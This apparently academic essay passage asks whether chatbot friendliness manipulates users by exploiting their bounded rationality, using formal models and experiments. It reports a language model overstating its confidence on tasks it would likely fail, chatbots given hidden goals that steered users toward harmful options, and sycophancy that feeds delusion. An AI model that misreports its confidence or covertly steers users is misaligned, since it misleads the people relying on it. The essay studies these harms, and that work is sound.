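An experiment could test that prediction for chatbots by giving people either a warm or a plain assistant for a month, with equal accuracy and regular feedback, and then secretly making both less accurate. If McAllister's idea applies to machines, the people with the warm assistant would need to see more errors before they stopped following its advice.

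## Manipulation defined as the exploitation of bounded rationality

Suppose B's praise makes the user trust it more. She might call this manipulation, while B's designers might call it good manners. One family of definitions tries to settle such disputes by looking at how the influence affects the person's reasoning. They define manipulation as the exploitation of a person's bounded rationality.

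### Three versions of the definition

On this definition, an influence is manipulative if it works through a limit in the target's reasoning that a fuller evaluation would correct. It must affect what she believes or does, and that effect must shrink or disappear once she evaluates the influence fully.

The result depends on what she is supposed to evaluate. If a fuller evaluation meant working out the pharmacology herself, A's good record would also work through a limit on her rationality, because someone who has found the answer no longer needs a track record. All trust in experts would then count as manipulation. More plausibly, she should evaluate the cue by asking how well it indicates the assistant's reliability. A's record would still influence her after that evaluation, but a compliment that B gives everyone would not.

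*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that defining manipulation as "bypassing rationality" covers both too much and too little. It covers too much because we accept most testimony at face value and often respond to heuristics without anyone manipulating us. This reading answers that half of the objection, since testimony from a credible source, like a founded heuristic, survives an evaluation of the cue. The other half is harder to answer. The definition covers too little because charm and peer pressure may not bypass reason at all. If a woman knows exactly what a charming friend is up to and gives in because she enjoys his company, there may be no error for a fuller evaluation to correct.

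The definition comes in three versions, each stricter than the one before:

- In the bare version, it is enough that the influence works through the limit.
- In the selection version, the influence must also be there because it works through the limit.
- In the harm version, it must also leave the target worse off.

The selection version matches an exploited trust heuristic, which is a trust heuristic triggered by a cue that was chosen because it raises trust, whether or not the system is trustworthy. Nobody has to understand why the cue works. A developer might keep whichever of two tested greetings leads to longer conversations, or train a model on users' ratings, which reinforces whatever users like.

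A developer can exploit users' bounded rationality even with good intentions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people as having an impulsive self and a long-run self, and treats the long-run self's preferences as the real ones. In the model, a platform designed to maximise users' welfare can still fail to do so if it infers what they want from their clicks, because some clicks come from the impulsive self.

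### A rapport bonus of 0.15

A small model shows where the three versions differ. The user follows advice when her estimate of its reliability exceeds 0.70. This threshold would make sense if she gained 3 points by following right advice and lost 7 by following wrong advice, because her average gain from following advice with reliability p would then be 3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7 points, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.70. Rapport adds 0.15 to her estimate but contains no information about reliability.

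| True reliability | Her estimate without rapport | Her estimate with rapport | Effect on her decision | Average result of following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Causes a mistake | −1.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | None | +1.0 |
| 0.75, with unfounded distrust of 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Corrects a mistake | +0.5 |

If B's designers chose its warmth because it raises trust, the three versions classify the cases as follows.

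| True reliability | Bare version | Selection version | Harm version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| 0.80 | Manipulates her belief, not her decision | Manipulates her belief, not her decision | Not manipulative |
| 0.75, with distrust | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |

If the designers had made B warm for some other reason, such as to comfort frightened patients, none of the cases would count as manipulative under the selection or harm versions, but their classifications under the bare version would stay the same.

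When B's reliability is 0.80, rapport does not change her decision today, but it has raised her estimate of that reliability well above the truth. If an update later cut B's reliability to 0.60 and her estimate fell by the same amount, she would still follow its advice. The harm version does not cover this case unless it also counts the risk of later mistakes.

At 0.75, two errors cancel out and she does what a fully informed person would do, so it may seem odd to say that the designers manipulated her. On the other hand, they didn't know about her distrust, and they would have pushed just as hard if B's reliability had been 0.60.

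The harm version also requires a measure of harm, and it makes more sense to count the expected loss of one point than to count only actual injuries. Advice with a reliability of 0.60 is right more often than not, so most people who follow it will be fine. If only actual injuries counted, luck would determine whether B's designers had manipulated a given user.

The verdict is further complicated because designers usually choose one tone for all users. For a user without distrust, rapport changes the decision only when reliability is between 0.55 and 0.70, and the change is always a mistake. For a user with a distrust of 0.10, rapport changes the decision when reliability is between 0.65 and 0.80, and the change is an improvement in two thirds of that range. If reliability is evenly distributed across these ranges, the warm tone does more good than harm only when more than three quarters of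 users are distrustful.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of exploitation in online shopping. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), contains the equations and proofs.

A platform offers a user one of several products at a time and sets a price. Each product has a quality θ of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the user learns about it only through bad news. Only bad products produce bad news, and they do so at a rate γ unless they are glossy, which means that something such as an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides their faults. A share λ of bad products, and no good ones, start out glossy. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ and doesn't return.

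Let μ be the user's probability that a product is good, and λₜ her probability that it is still glossy if it is bad. As long as she uses it and gets no bad news, these change as follows:

dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λₜ)γ

dλₜ/dt = λₜ((1 − λₜ)γ − ρ)

In the first equation, μ rises while no bad news arrives, but it rises less if gloss could be hiding the faults. When bad news arrives, μ drops to zero. The platform charges μ, the most she is willing to pay, so at each moment she gains θ − μ.

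At first, neither side knows which products are glossy. The platform offers the product she rates most highly until bad news arrives, then moves on to the next. She breaks even on average because she pays what she expects to get and her expectations are correct.

The platform then uses AI and data on similar customers to find out which products started out glossy. The user still knows that gloss exists and applies Bayes' theorem correctly. Her only mistake is that she doesn't realise the platform can recognise gloss, so she learns nothing from its choice of what to offer.

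Suppose she gives every product a 50% chance of being good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. She will pay 0.50 for any of them. The platform knows that the glossy ones are worthless and that the others have a 67% chance of being good. If it steers her to a product without gloss, she gets something worth 0.67 on average for her 0.50, but if it steers her to a glossy one, she gets nothing of value.

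The platform's behavior depends on how long it can keep selling each product. Suppose a bad product without gloss produces bad news after a month on average. The table gives the chance that the user has still received no bad news.

| Product | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No gloss, quality unknown | 68% | 67% |
| Glossy, gloss lasts about a week on average | 7% | Almost 0% |
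| Glossy, gloss lasts a year on average | 85% | 40% |

When a product's gloss is short-lived, the platform can't make much money from it because the user would soon discover the fault. The platform therefore steers her away from glossy products, and she ends up better off than before the platform had the data. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect.

When gloss is long-lasting, a glossy product is safer to sell for a while, because it can't disappoint the user yet and an ordinary one might. Each month without bad news also raises her confidence, and with it the price. If gloss lasts a year on average, she would pay 0.50 for the worthless product at first, 0.69 after three months and 0.83 after a year. This is the manipulation effect. In this example the ordinary product does better over twelve months, so a patient platform needs longer-lasting gloss to profit from the effect.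 But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, however patient the platform is, its data make the user worse off if gloss fades slowly enough and better off if it fades fast enough. The data increase the platform's profits in both cases.

Adding a product can raise the platform's profits and lower the user's welfare. This happens when gloss is long-lived, the user's initial opinions of the products are similar, and there are already enough products. In the example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the platform has at least one glossy product to offer 44% of the time if it stocks two products and 94% of the time if it stocks ten.

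A more suspicious user could protect herself by treating any offer other than her own favourite as a trick. The platform could then no longer use its data against her, though it couldn't use them to help her either. The harm therefore depends on a limit in her reasoning. Acemoglu and colleagues reserve the term "behavioral manipulation" for influence that harms consumers, so they are using the version of the definition that requires harm.

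### From products to conversations

In a conversation, quality would correspond to the assistant's reliability, gloss to rapport, and bad news to the user's discovery of a mistake. Rapport could delay that discovery if a user who likes the assistant checks it less often or makes excuses for it. Based on the model, this would be worst when rapport lasts a long time.

The comparison fails in an important way because the user's rapport is with the adviser, whereas gloss belongs to a single product. In the model, nothing the user learns or feels about one product affects her view of another. But if she has spent weeks talking to B about recipes and her sister's wedding, she brings that rapport to her first question about medicines. The bonus then applies in full on a subject where she has no record of B's accuracy to set against it. A recipe that ruins dinner might also make her doubt B's medical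 advice, so a developer could lose more from one obvious mistake than the platform loses from one bad product.

In the model, gloss also always indicates low quality and can only fade. A warm assistant, however, may be excellent, and its rapport with a user may grow as they interact more, though the evidence on whether this happens with chatbots is mixed.

Finally, gloss does harm by hiding bad news, so it can't do much harm where bad news is rare. Suppose a bad assistant's errors about medicines came to light only once every 20 months on average. Even without rapport, it would have an 86% chance of going three months without being caught, so there would be little learning for rapport to slow down. Rapport can still do harm on such questions by raising trust from the start, as the 0.15 bonus does.

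### When good reasoning is no protection

The user in the glossiness model could have avoided the harm by thinking about why the platform made its offer, but better reasoning doesn't always help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs perfectly while talking to a chatbot that tends to validate them. She can still become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. This can happen even when the chatbot never makes false claims, and even when she knows that it may be sycophantic.

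Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, separate the part of a loss that better reasoning could prevent from the part it couldn't. In their model, an AI agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and the user decides whether to pay the agent to do the task or do it herself. The agent may care only about its fees. If the user assumed that all reports were honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck and the agent could safely exaggerate, so honest reporting is never an equilibrium.

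They then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this behaviour loses the user 68% of the possible gains from delegating, and that 71% of this loss is due to information missing from the reports. She therefore cannot recover about 48% of the possible gains, but she could recover the remaining 20% by interpreting the reports better.

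If manipulation means exploiting a limit that a fuller evaluation would correct, only the recoverable part of this loss can count as manipulation, even though the agent exaggerates in the same way throughout. Bounded rationality could be taken to include limited information as well as limited thinking, but then every successful lie would exploit it, because a lie takes advantage of what its victim doesn't know. People who regard deception as a kind of manipulation may accept that, but the definition would no longer be specific to shortcuts.

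### Definitions in AI research

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, offer a definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. Such a system manipulates a person if she responds to something it communicates in a way that benefits the system, and if at least one of the following caused her response:

- the communication bypassed her rational deliberation;
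- she adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion;
- she was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her if she refused.

A response benefits the system if it improves the system's score on its objective, for instance by earning more reward. The definition requires neither intent nor harm. Kenton and colleagues added the benefit condition to pick out behaviour that the objective encourages, rather than random errors. This brings the definition close to the selection version, but a response can also earn a reward by accident.

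Their first example of possible manipulation is a system that charms someone with compliments, praise or superficial sympathy. They admit that the definition may be too broad, since it could cover graphic warnings about smoking and jokes that depend on the listener briefly believing something false. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather flag too many cases than too few.

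*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include and explains what is difficult about each. It doesn't settle on a definition.

| Feature | What it means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Influencing people would increase the system's reward in training | A system may never act on an incentive, and an untrained one could manipulate by chance |
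| Intent | The system behaves as if it plans how the influence will serve its objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | It is unclear which facts she has to be unaware of |
| Harm | She would have been better off if the system had not acted | Someone has to decide which changes in a person are bad |

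Incentives and intent are two ways to make the selection version more precise. Carroll and colleagues point out that, without a requirement of intent, a system that found a harmful trick by trying random actions would count as manipulating people. But incentives and intent together can't be enough for manipulation, because a program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what its students believe.

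None of the three versions requires manipulation to be covert, although Carroll and colleagues think it probably has to be. A user might know that B's designers made it friendly to win her trust and still overrate it. Similarly, flattery worked on Fogg and Nass's participants even though they knew it was automatic.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses assistants that subvert people's deliberation in a non-transparent way that is likely to benefit the AI, its designers or a third party more than the user. This condition is weaker than requiring that the user end up worse off. If B's advice gained her £1 and its developer £10, the outcome would favour the developer even though she was better off.

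*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting heuristics or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation always causes process harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for them. In the case where rapport corrects the user's distrust, deliberate exploitation would cause process harm but no outcome harm. The EU's AI Act is closer to the version that requires harm, since it prohibits manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

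Their definition builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which describes rationality as making coherent inferences that let people act in line with their goals and beliefs. The paper notes that laypeople often think rational decisions exclude emotion, even though considering emotions could improve their well-being. Showing that an assistant provoked an emotion is therefore not enough to show that it manipulated someone.

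### Testing for exploitation

An experiment on exploitation has to show that a cue changed people's minds by taking advantage of a limit on their reasoning. Ideally, it would give people advice with or without a suspect cue, and help half of each group to evaluate the cue before they decide. Suppose the cue raises the share who choose a bad option from 40% to 60% without help, but only from 30% to 33% with help. The cue's effect is then 20 percentage points without help and 3 with it, so 17 points depend on a limit that a fuller evaluation corrects. Neither of the two experiments below has this design, but each tests part of the definition.

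Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of cards. The cards and the model both argued for one side. Two versions of the model had the same kind of hidden goal. One had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while the other's instructions didn't mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

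In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use one, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet both versions of the model changed people's opinions and actions about equally, and both were more effective than the cards on three of the four measures. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing opinions, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus. On supplements, it reversed more opinions than either the cards or the version without manipulative instructions, which was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

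These results give little support to the idea that exploitation explains most of the model's influence. If it did, more than tripling the rate of manipulative tactics should have made a clearer difference to people's views on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people who discussed the investments may have engaged more deeply with the technical details than those who read the cards, which is nearly the opposite of exploitation. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, and those in which it maligned others were more likely to. These are correlations, however, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

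The study measures how often a model uses certain tactics and how much people's opinions change, but not whether those opinions would survive a fuller evaluation. It also provides almost no evidence about rapport. The eight tactics it counted include false urgency and pressure to conform, but not flattery, and the researchers leave companionship and romance to future work.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025), 233 people discussed purchases or emotional problems with an agent based on GPT-4o. In each of three scenarios, participants rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The researchers designed one option to be the best and the others to be harmful, such as a product that doesn't exist or a cheap device with an expensive subscription. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden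 goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of cases in which people's preferences shifted.

| Agent | Purchases: to a harmful option | Purchases: towards the best option | Emotional problems: to a harmful option | Emotional problems: towards the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
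| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases.) Most people found all three agents helpful. Nobody who discussed purchases with the neutral agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose agent had a hidden goal and 29% of those whose agent also had the tactics.

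This experiment tests outcome harm better than the Gemini studies, in which no fund or supplement was clearly the wrong choice. It also comes closer to showing that people could have corrected their mistakes. They had descriptions of all four options, and many moved towards the best one with the neutral agent's help. But the agents differed in what they recommended as well as in how they argued. An adviser who sincerely preferred the wrong fitness tracker might have misled people too. The products were also fictional, so participants had nothing to lose and couldn't look up reviews.

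Sabour and colleagues included flattery among the tactics, describing it as excessive praise that creates artificial rapport. The agent given the list of tactics used flattery in about 14% of its replies on purchases and 15% on emotional problems. It tried to associate the harmful option with pleasant feelings more often, in 30% and 46% of replies respectively. Yet it caused no more harmful choices than the agent without the list. This doesn't show that flattery is ineffective, because the agent without the list could also flatter people, and the published breakdown of tactics doesn't cover that agent.

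## Whether building rapport exploits bounded rationality

B's designers could agree that people reason under tight limits and still deny that friendliness manipulates anyone. The argument against them has three premises:

1. Rapport raises trust through shortcuts and not through evidence of reliability.
2. An influence exploits a person's bounded rationality if it would not move her after a fuller evaluation.
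3. Exploiting a person's bounded rationality is manipulation.

If a fuller evaluation depends only on evidence, then building rapport is manipulation, whether a chatbot or a nurse does it. It is hard to believe that every kind word is manipulative, so at least one premise is probably too strong.

### What attentive talk reveals

Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people's trust in chatbots often comes from design choices that take advantage of cognitive biases rather than from anything the system has shown it can do. This is close to the premise that rapport is no evidence of reliability. They recommend thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals the company sets.

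Their comparison also suggests an objection. In the studies of selling they cite, effective salespeople show empathy and listen actively, but they also have deep product knowledge and integrity. A salesperson who listens well finds out what the customer needs, so a customer who notices this has some evidence about whether to take the salesperson's advice.

A chatbot's attentive talk can be evidence of the same kind. Suppose the user writes that she took one medicine at eight and wants to take the other before bed, and B repeats this back correctly before answering. She now knows that B hasn't misread her question, and a misreading would have made good advice unlikely. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, chatbots gained trust by showing that they understood people's feelings, but not by appearing to share them. Of these two kinds of empathy, the one that raised trust also comes closer to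 being evidence.

Rapport can also improve the advice by leading people to share relevant facts. Of every 100 people who ask about these two medicines, suppose 20 also take a herbal remedy that changes the answer, and the assistant is wrong only when it doesn't know about the remedy. If half of the 20 mention it unprompted, the assistant gives 10 people a wrong answer and is 90% reliable. If a few minutes of friendly talk lead 16 of them to mention it, the assistant gives only 4 people a wrong answer and is 96% reliable. People can then reasonably trust the assistant more after the friendly talk, because it made the assistant more reliable.

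These figures are invented. Gulati and Oliver think people share more freely with a text chatbot because there is no face to judge them, but none of the experiments described so far measured whether what people shared improved the advice. The gain could also disappear if the developer trained the model further to make it warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made 8.6 percentage points more errors on medical questions, which would more than cancel a gain of 6 points.

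A defender of the premise can accept all this and still apply the argument to the trust that the evidence doesn't justify. If rapport raises the user's estimate of reliability by 0.15, as in the earlier example, and the fuller history justifies an increase of 0.06, no evidence supports the other 0.09. Repeating a question correctly shows that B understood it, not that B knows the answer. Some friendly behaviour neither shows understanding nor draws out facts. B would have thanked her for confiding in it and praised her question whatever she had typed. So the premise is true of B's compliments, but not of everything that builds rapport.

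### A standard for the fuller evaluation

The premise about exploitation compares the user with someone who evaluates more fully, so we need to specify who that is. As we saw, she should evaluate the cue and not the pharmacology, since otherwise even trusting A because of its record would count as being exploited. We still need to settle whether the standard is what she would think of the cue with more time or what she ought to think of it.

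More time to think may not help the user. Fogg and Nass's participants thought better of a computer that flattered them, even though they knew the praise was automatic. If the user still trusted B more after an hour's thought, B's flattery would pass the test even though it was still empty.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) suggests a better standard. In his view, good reflection is actively open-minded and helps a person achieve her goals, and manipulation is designed to prevent such reflection or the choice it would lead to. The user wants safe advice, so good reflection would lead her to ask how often friendly assistants are accurate, and to give B's manner only as much weight as that rate supports.

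| Standard of comparison | A's record of right answers | B's praise for every question |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoner without limits | Has no effect, so A exploits her | Has no effect, so B exploits her |
| The same user with more time | Still raises her trust | May still raise her trust |
| The same user, weighing the cue correctly | Still raises her trust | Has no effect, so B exploits her |

Only the last standard reliably separates the two assistants. Its drawback is that the user may not know how common friendliness is among chatbots. Someone who had never used another chatbot could reason perfectly about B and still overrate its warmth. Her mistake would then come from ignorance rather than a limit on her reasoning.

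A different objection comes from ecological rationality, the view that a rule of thumb is reasonable if it fits its surroundings. A busy person who uses a good shortcut is reasoning well, so it seems odd to say that anyone has exploited a limit in her reasoning. Suppose that working out what B's manner shows takes effort equivalent to 0.2 units of harm, and that skipping this step leads her to a wrong decision 5 times in 100. If a mistake about a recipe does 1 unit of harm, skipping the step does 0.05 units on average, which is less than the effort it saves, so she is right to skip it. If a mistake about medicines does 30 units of harm, the average rises to 1.5, and she should not skip it.

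But someone can exploit a person who is reasoning well. A commuter who reads on the train instead of guarding her wallet is being sensible, yet a pickpocket who takes it still exploits her inattention. If the wallet had slipped out of her bag, nobody would have exploited anything. Good shortcuts can therefore be exploited, but the premise is incomplete. Whether B exploits the user's shortcut seems to depend partly on why B is friendly, and the premise covers only how the friendliness affects her.

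### Influence that bypasses reason

The premise that exploitation is manipulation resembles a popular definition of manipulation as bypassing or subverting a person's rational capacities. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) quotes a version by T. M. Wilkinson, who adds that manipulators treat people as "tools and fools".

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives an example that supports the premise. A very ill ninety-year-old woman demands an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. He knows she would keep insisting if he told her that 90% of patients survive it, so he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% do not, and she decides against it. The doctor used a weakness that was already in her reasoning rather than creating one, and that seems enough to count as manipulation.

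Gorin nevertheless rejects the definition, because people can manipulate others without bypassing or subverting their reason. The usual examples are charm and peer pressure, for which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* cites the philosopher Marcia Baron among others. In Gorin's own example, which is closer to chatbots, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time. He spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her throughout, even though she had good evidence for trusting him. A developer could similarly offer two months of excellent shopping advice so that users would later believe its paid recommendations. A's spotless record could therefore be used to manipulate users just as easily as B's charm.

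These examples don't refute the three-premise argument, which requires only that exploitation be enough for manipulation, not that it be the only way to manipulate people. But they do mean that B's designers couldn't rule out manipulation just by refuting the argument, because charm might be manipulative for some other reason.

The argument faces a more serious problem if an influence can exploit bounded rationality and still be innocent. Testimony is not a good example, because it holds up when the cue is evaluated, if the source is credible. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets may also hold up when evaluated more fully, provided the fear they cause matches the danger.

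The clearest counterexample to the argument is dressing up for an interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that smart clothes on a single occasion are weak evidence of what someone is like from day to day. An interviewer who weighed a candidate's suit correctly would give it almost no weight, so if it impresses her, the argument implies that he has manipulated her. Hardly anyone would call this manipulation. A chatbot's courteous greeting is a lot like wearing a suit to an interview.

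Philosophers also disagree about whether shortcuts bypass reason. Much of this debate is about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to them. Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, argues that nudging people's beliefs bypasses reasoning altogether, at least in the crudest cases. B's compliments are a problem on either view. Even if a friend's warmth gives us a reason to expect good will, software that is equally warm to everyone gives the same signal without the good will behind it.

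### From engaging reflection to respecting it

In 2015 Sunstein proposed that an attempt to influence someone's choice is manipulative to the degree that it fails to sufficiently engage her powers of reflection. The word "sufficiently" is meant to exclude innocent influence. Without it, he notes, the definition might cover a good friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice.

On this definition, manipulation comes in degrees. Sunstein is willing to call it mildly manipulative to warn people that a risk will triple when it would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, even though the warning is true. He also takes the relationship into account. A job applicant may try to make an employer like him, since both know what the meeting is for, but someone who studied psychology to steer her friends would be using them as instruments.

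This deals with the suit, but it leaves open how much reflection is sufficient. Sunstein says the vagueness is deliberate. He offers one helpful sign: people who find out about the influence often feel betrayed, and with good reason. The user would hardly feel betrayed to learn that B greets everyone by name, but she might if she learned that its developer had tested forty greetings and kept the one after which people checked the fewest answers.

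Sunstein also thinks that people can consent to manipulation, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique that will help him stop drinking. Some users ask their chatbots to be friendly, but a user who chooses a cheerful chatbot because she enjoys its manner hasn't agreed to be less critical of what it says about medicines.

A decade later, *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This is an improvement, because one can respect a capacity without engaging it. Saying "good morning", for example, neither engages nor disrespects anyone's deliberation. B could be very warm and still leave the user's judgement intact if it also gave its sources, admitted its doubts and didn't hurry her. If warmth replaced those things, the charge of disrespect would be much more plausible.

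Sunstein says in *Manipulation*, the book that this chapter opens, that he doesn't intend his definition to cover every case. He also thinks we can define manipulation before deciding when it is wrong, since a manipulative act may be good. So even if the three-premise argument succeeded, it would not show that B's designers had done anything wrong.

The new definition is the best reply to the counterexamples, but adopting it means giving up the original premise. If manipulation means failing to respect someone's judgement, exploiting a shortcut is manipulation only when it is disrespectful, and we still have to explain when it is.

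### Four conditions to add

We can make the definition more precise by adding a condition to the bare version, on which an influence is manipulative whenever it works through a limit in a person's reasoning. There are four plausible candidates:

- **No information:** in this setting, the cue does not go with reliability.
- **Selection:** the cue is there because it raises trust, whether or not the assistant is reliable.
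- **Insensitivity:** the cue makes trust respond less to the assistant's errors.
- **Harm:** the influence is likely to leave the user worse off.

The harm version in the previous section also included selection, but here each condition stands alone, so that we can see what it contributes.

The no-information condition excuses A, whose record is good evidence, and anyone else who relies on a well-founded heuristic, but not the man in the suit.

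The selection condition excuses someone who is friendly out of habit. But the fact that every tone has some effect on trust doesn't justify choosing a chatbot's tone for that effect. Designers may object that a chatbot has to have some tone, so choosing one can't be manipulation. People have defended nudges in a similar way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

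The insensitivity condition draws on the idea that warranted trust changes when reliability does. It is close to several accounts of manipulation in the encyclopedia. In later work, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. One objection in the encyclopedia is that there are many notions of reason, and these accounts leave open which one matters. That is less of a problem when deciding whether to trust an assistant, because its right and wrong answers are clearly among the relevant reasons.

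The harm condition has a precedent in Anne Barnhill's definition, which covers influences that are typically not in the target's self-interest. Sunstein objects that someone can manipulate you into buying a car that you end up enjoying. But there is a practical reason to consider interests when the influence comes from a company's chatbot. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers the risk of manipulation particularly acute when the person and the AI have different goals, for example when the person's goal is to get emotional support and the AI's is to maximise a company's profits.

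### Five cases

In each of these cases, friendliness raises trust at least slightly through a mental shortcut. "Yes" means the case also meets the added condition and so counts as manipulative.

| Case | No information | Selection | Insensitivity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain polite greeting | Yes, very slightly | No | No | No |
| Small talk before a medical interview by an accurate assistant | In part | No | No | No |
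| Warmth that softens the discovery of an error | Yes | Depends on its origin | Yes | Yes |
| A friendly shopping assistant with undisclosed paid placements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charm used to overcome unfounded distrust | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether it lasts | No |

Only the shopping assistant is manipulative whichever condition we add. Suppose its developer tried several tones and kept the friendliest because customers then bought more of the products that brands had paid to promote, and blamed themselves when a purchase disappointed them. Much of the harm comes from hiding the paid placements, which would mislead customers even if the assistant were curt. The developer could test what friendliness adds by disclosing the placements and checking whether the friendly version still sold more of those products. Disclosure would also make the assistant more like Sunstein's job applicant,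 because customers would know its purpose.

The polite greeting is fairly clearly not manipulative. It counts as manipulation only under the no-information condition, because almost every assistant greets people, and even then only to a tiny degree. Sunstein says that improving someone's mood isn't manipulation if there is no attempt to influence her choices. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen uses the word much more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts many ways of easing social awkwardness as manipulation, but he doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad, so on his view it would hardly be a criticism to call the greeting manipulative.

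The verdict on small talk is also fairly stable, provided the designers included it because patients then give fuller histories. The unsupported part of the extra trust, 0.09 in the earlier example, still meets the no-information condition. The designers could reduce that part by having the assistant end the interview with a list of what it still doesn't know. But if they learned that small talk raised trust without improving the histories, and kept it because it raised trust, the case would meet the selection condition as well.

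Warmth after an error does more damage than it may seem to. Suppose the user thinks there is an 80% chance that an assistant is good, meaning right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is bad, meaning right only 60% of the time. A bad assistant errs eight times as often as a good one (40% against 5%), so each error should multiply her odds that it is bad by eight. As in the earlier example, she follows advice only if she expects it to be right more than 70% of the time. The first error should lower that expectation from 88% to 72%, and the second to 62%, so she should then stop following the assistant's advice.

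Now suppose the assistant apologises so charmingly that she treats each error as only twice as likely to come from a bad assistant as from a good one. Ignoring the right answers in between for simplicity, she will then follow its advice until the fourth error. If she gains 3 points from right advice and loses 7 from wrong advice, as before, then after the second error she should expect to lose about 0.8 points each time she follows it. The warmth therefore meets the harm condition, even though the assistant might still be good.

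Whether the apology meets the selection condition depends on why the developer included it. The developer may have kept it because users who received it stayed longer, or may simply have thought that an assistant should apologise for its mistakes. An apology can also reduce trust. If the assistant advised the user to recheck its earlier answers, she might well find more errors and respond to them sooner.

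Whether charm that overcomes unfounded distrust counts as exploitation depends entirely on the condition we choose. The charm is no evidence of reliability, and the designers chose it because it raises trust, but it leads the user to accept advice that is good for her. Gorin discusses a similar case, in which a doctor frames the options so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice she would endorse on reflection. He considers this manipulative but doesn't think it is wrong. Renzo's account could also cover the charm, because it includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

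Sunstein asks why someone who cared about another person's welfare would not try to persuade her rather than manipulate her. If an assistant has a good record, its designers could show that record to a user. If she refuses to look, charm may be the only way to get her to try the assistant. Charm would then be easiest to defend if it led her to ask a few questions whose answers she could check, so that her trust soon came to depend on the results.

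## What other accounts of manipulation say about charm

Charm is a standard counterexample to the idea that manipulation always bypasses reason, so it is a good test of alternative definitions. Philosophers have defined manipulation as hidden influence, trickery, pressure, or indifference to whether an influence gives people reasons. These accounts lead to different conclusions about B.

### Hidden influence

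In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In another paper from the same year, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call manipulation simply hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of.

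This definition works well for influences that succeed because people don't notice them. The students who found a digital figure more persuasive when it copied their head movements could hardly have guarded against copying they hadn't noticed. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, since someone threatened with a gun knows why he is complying.

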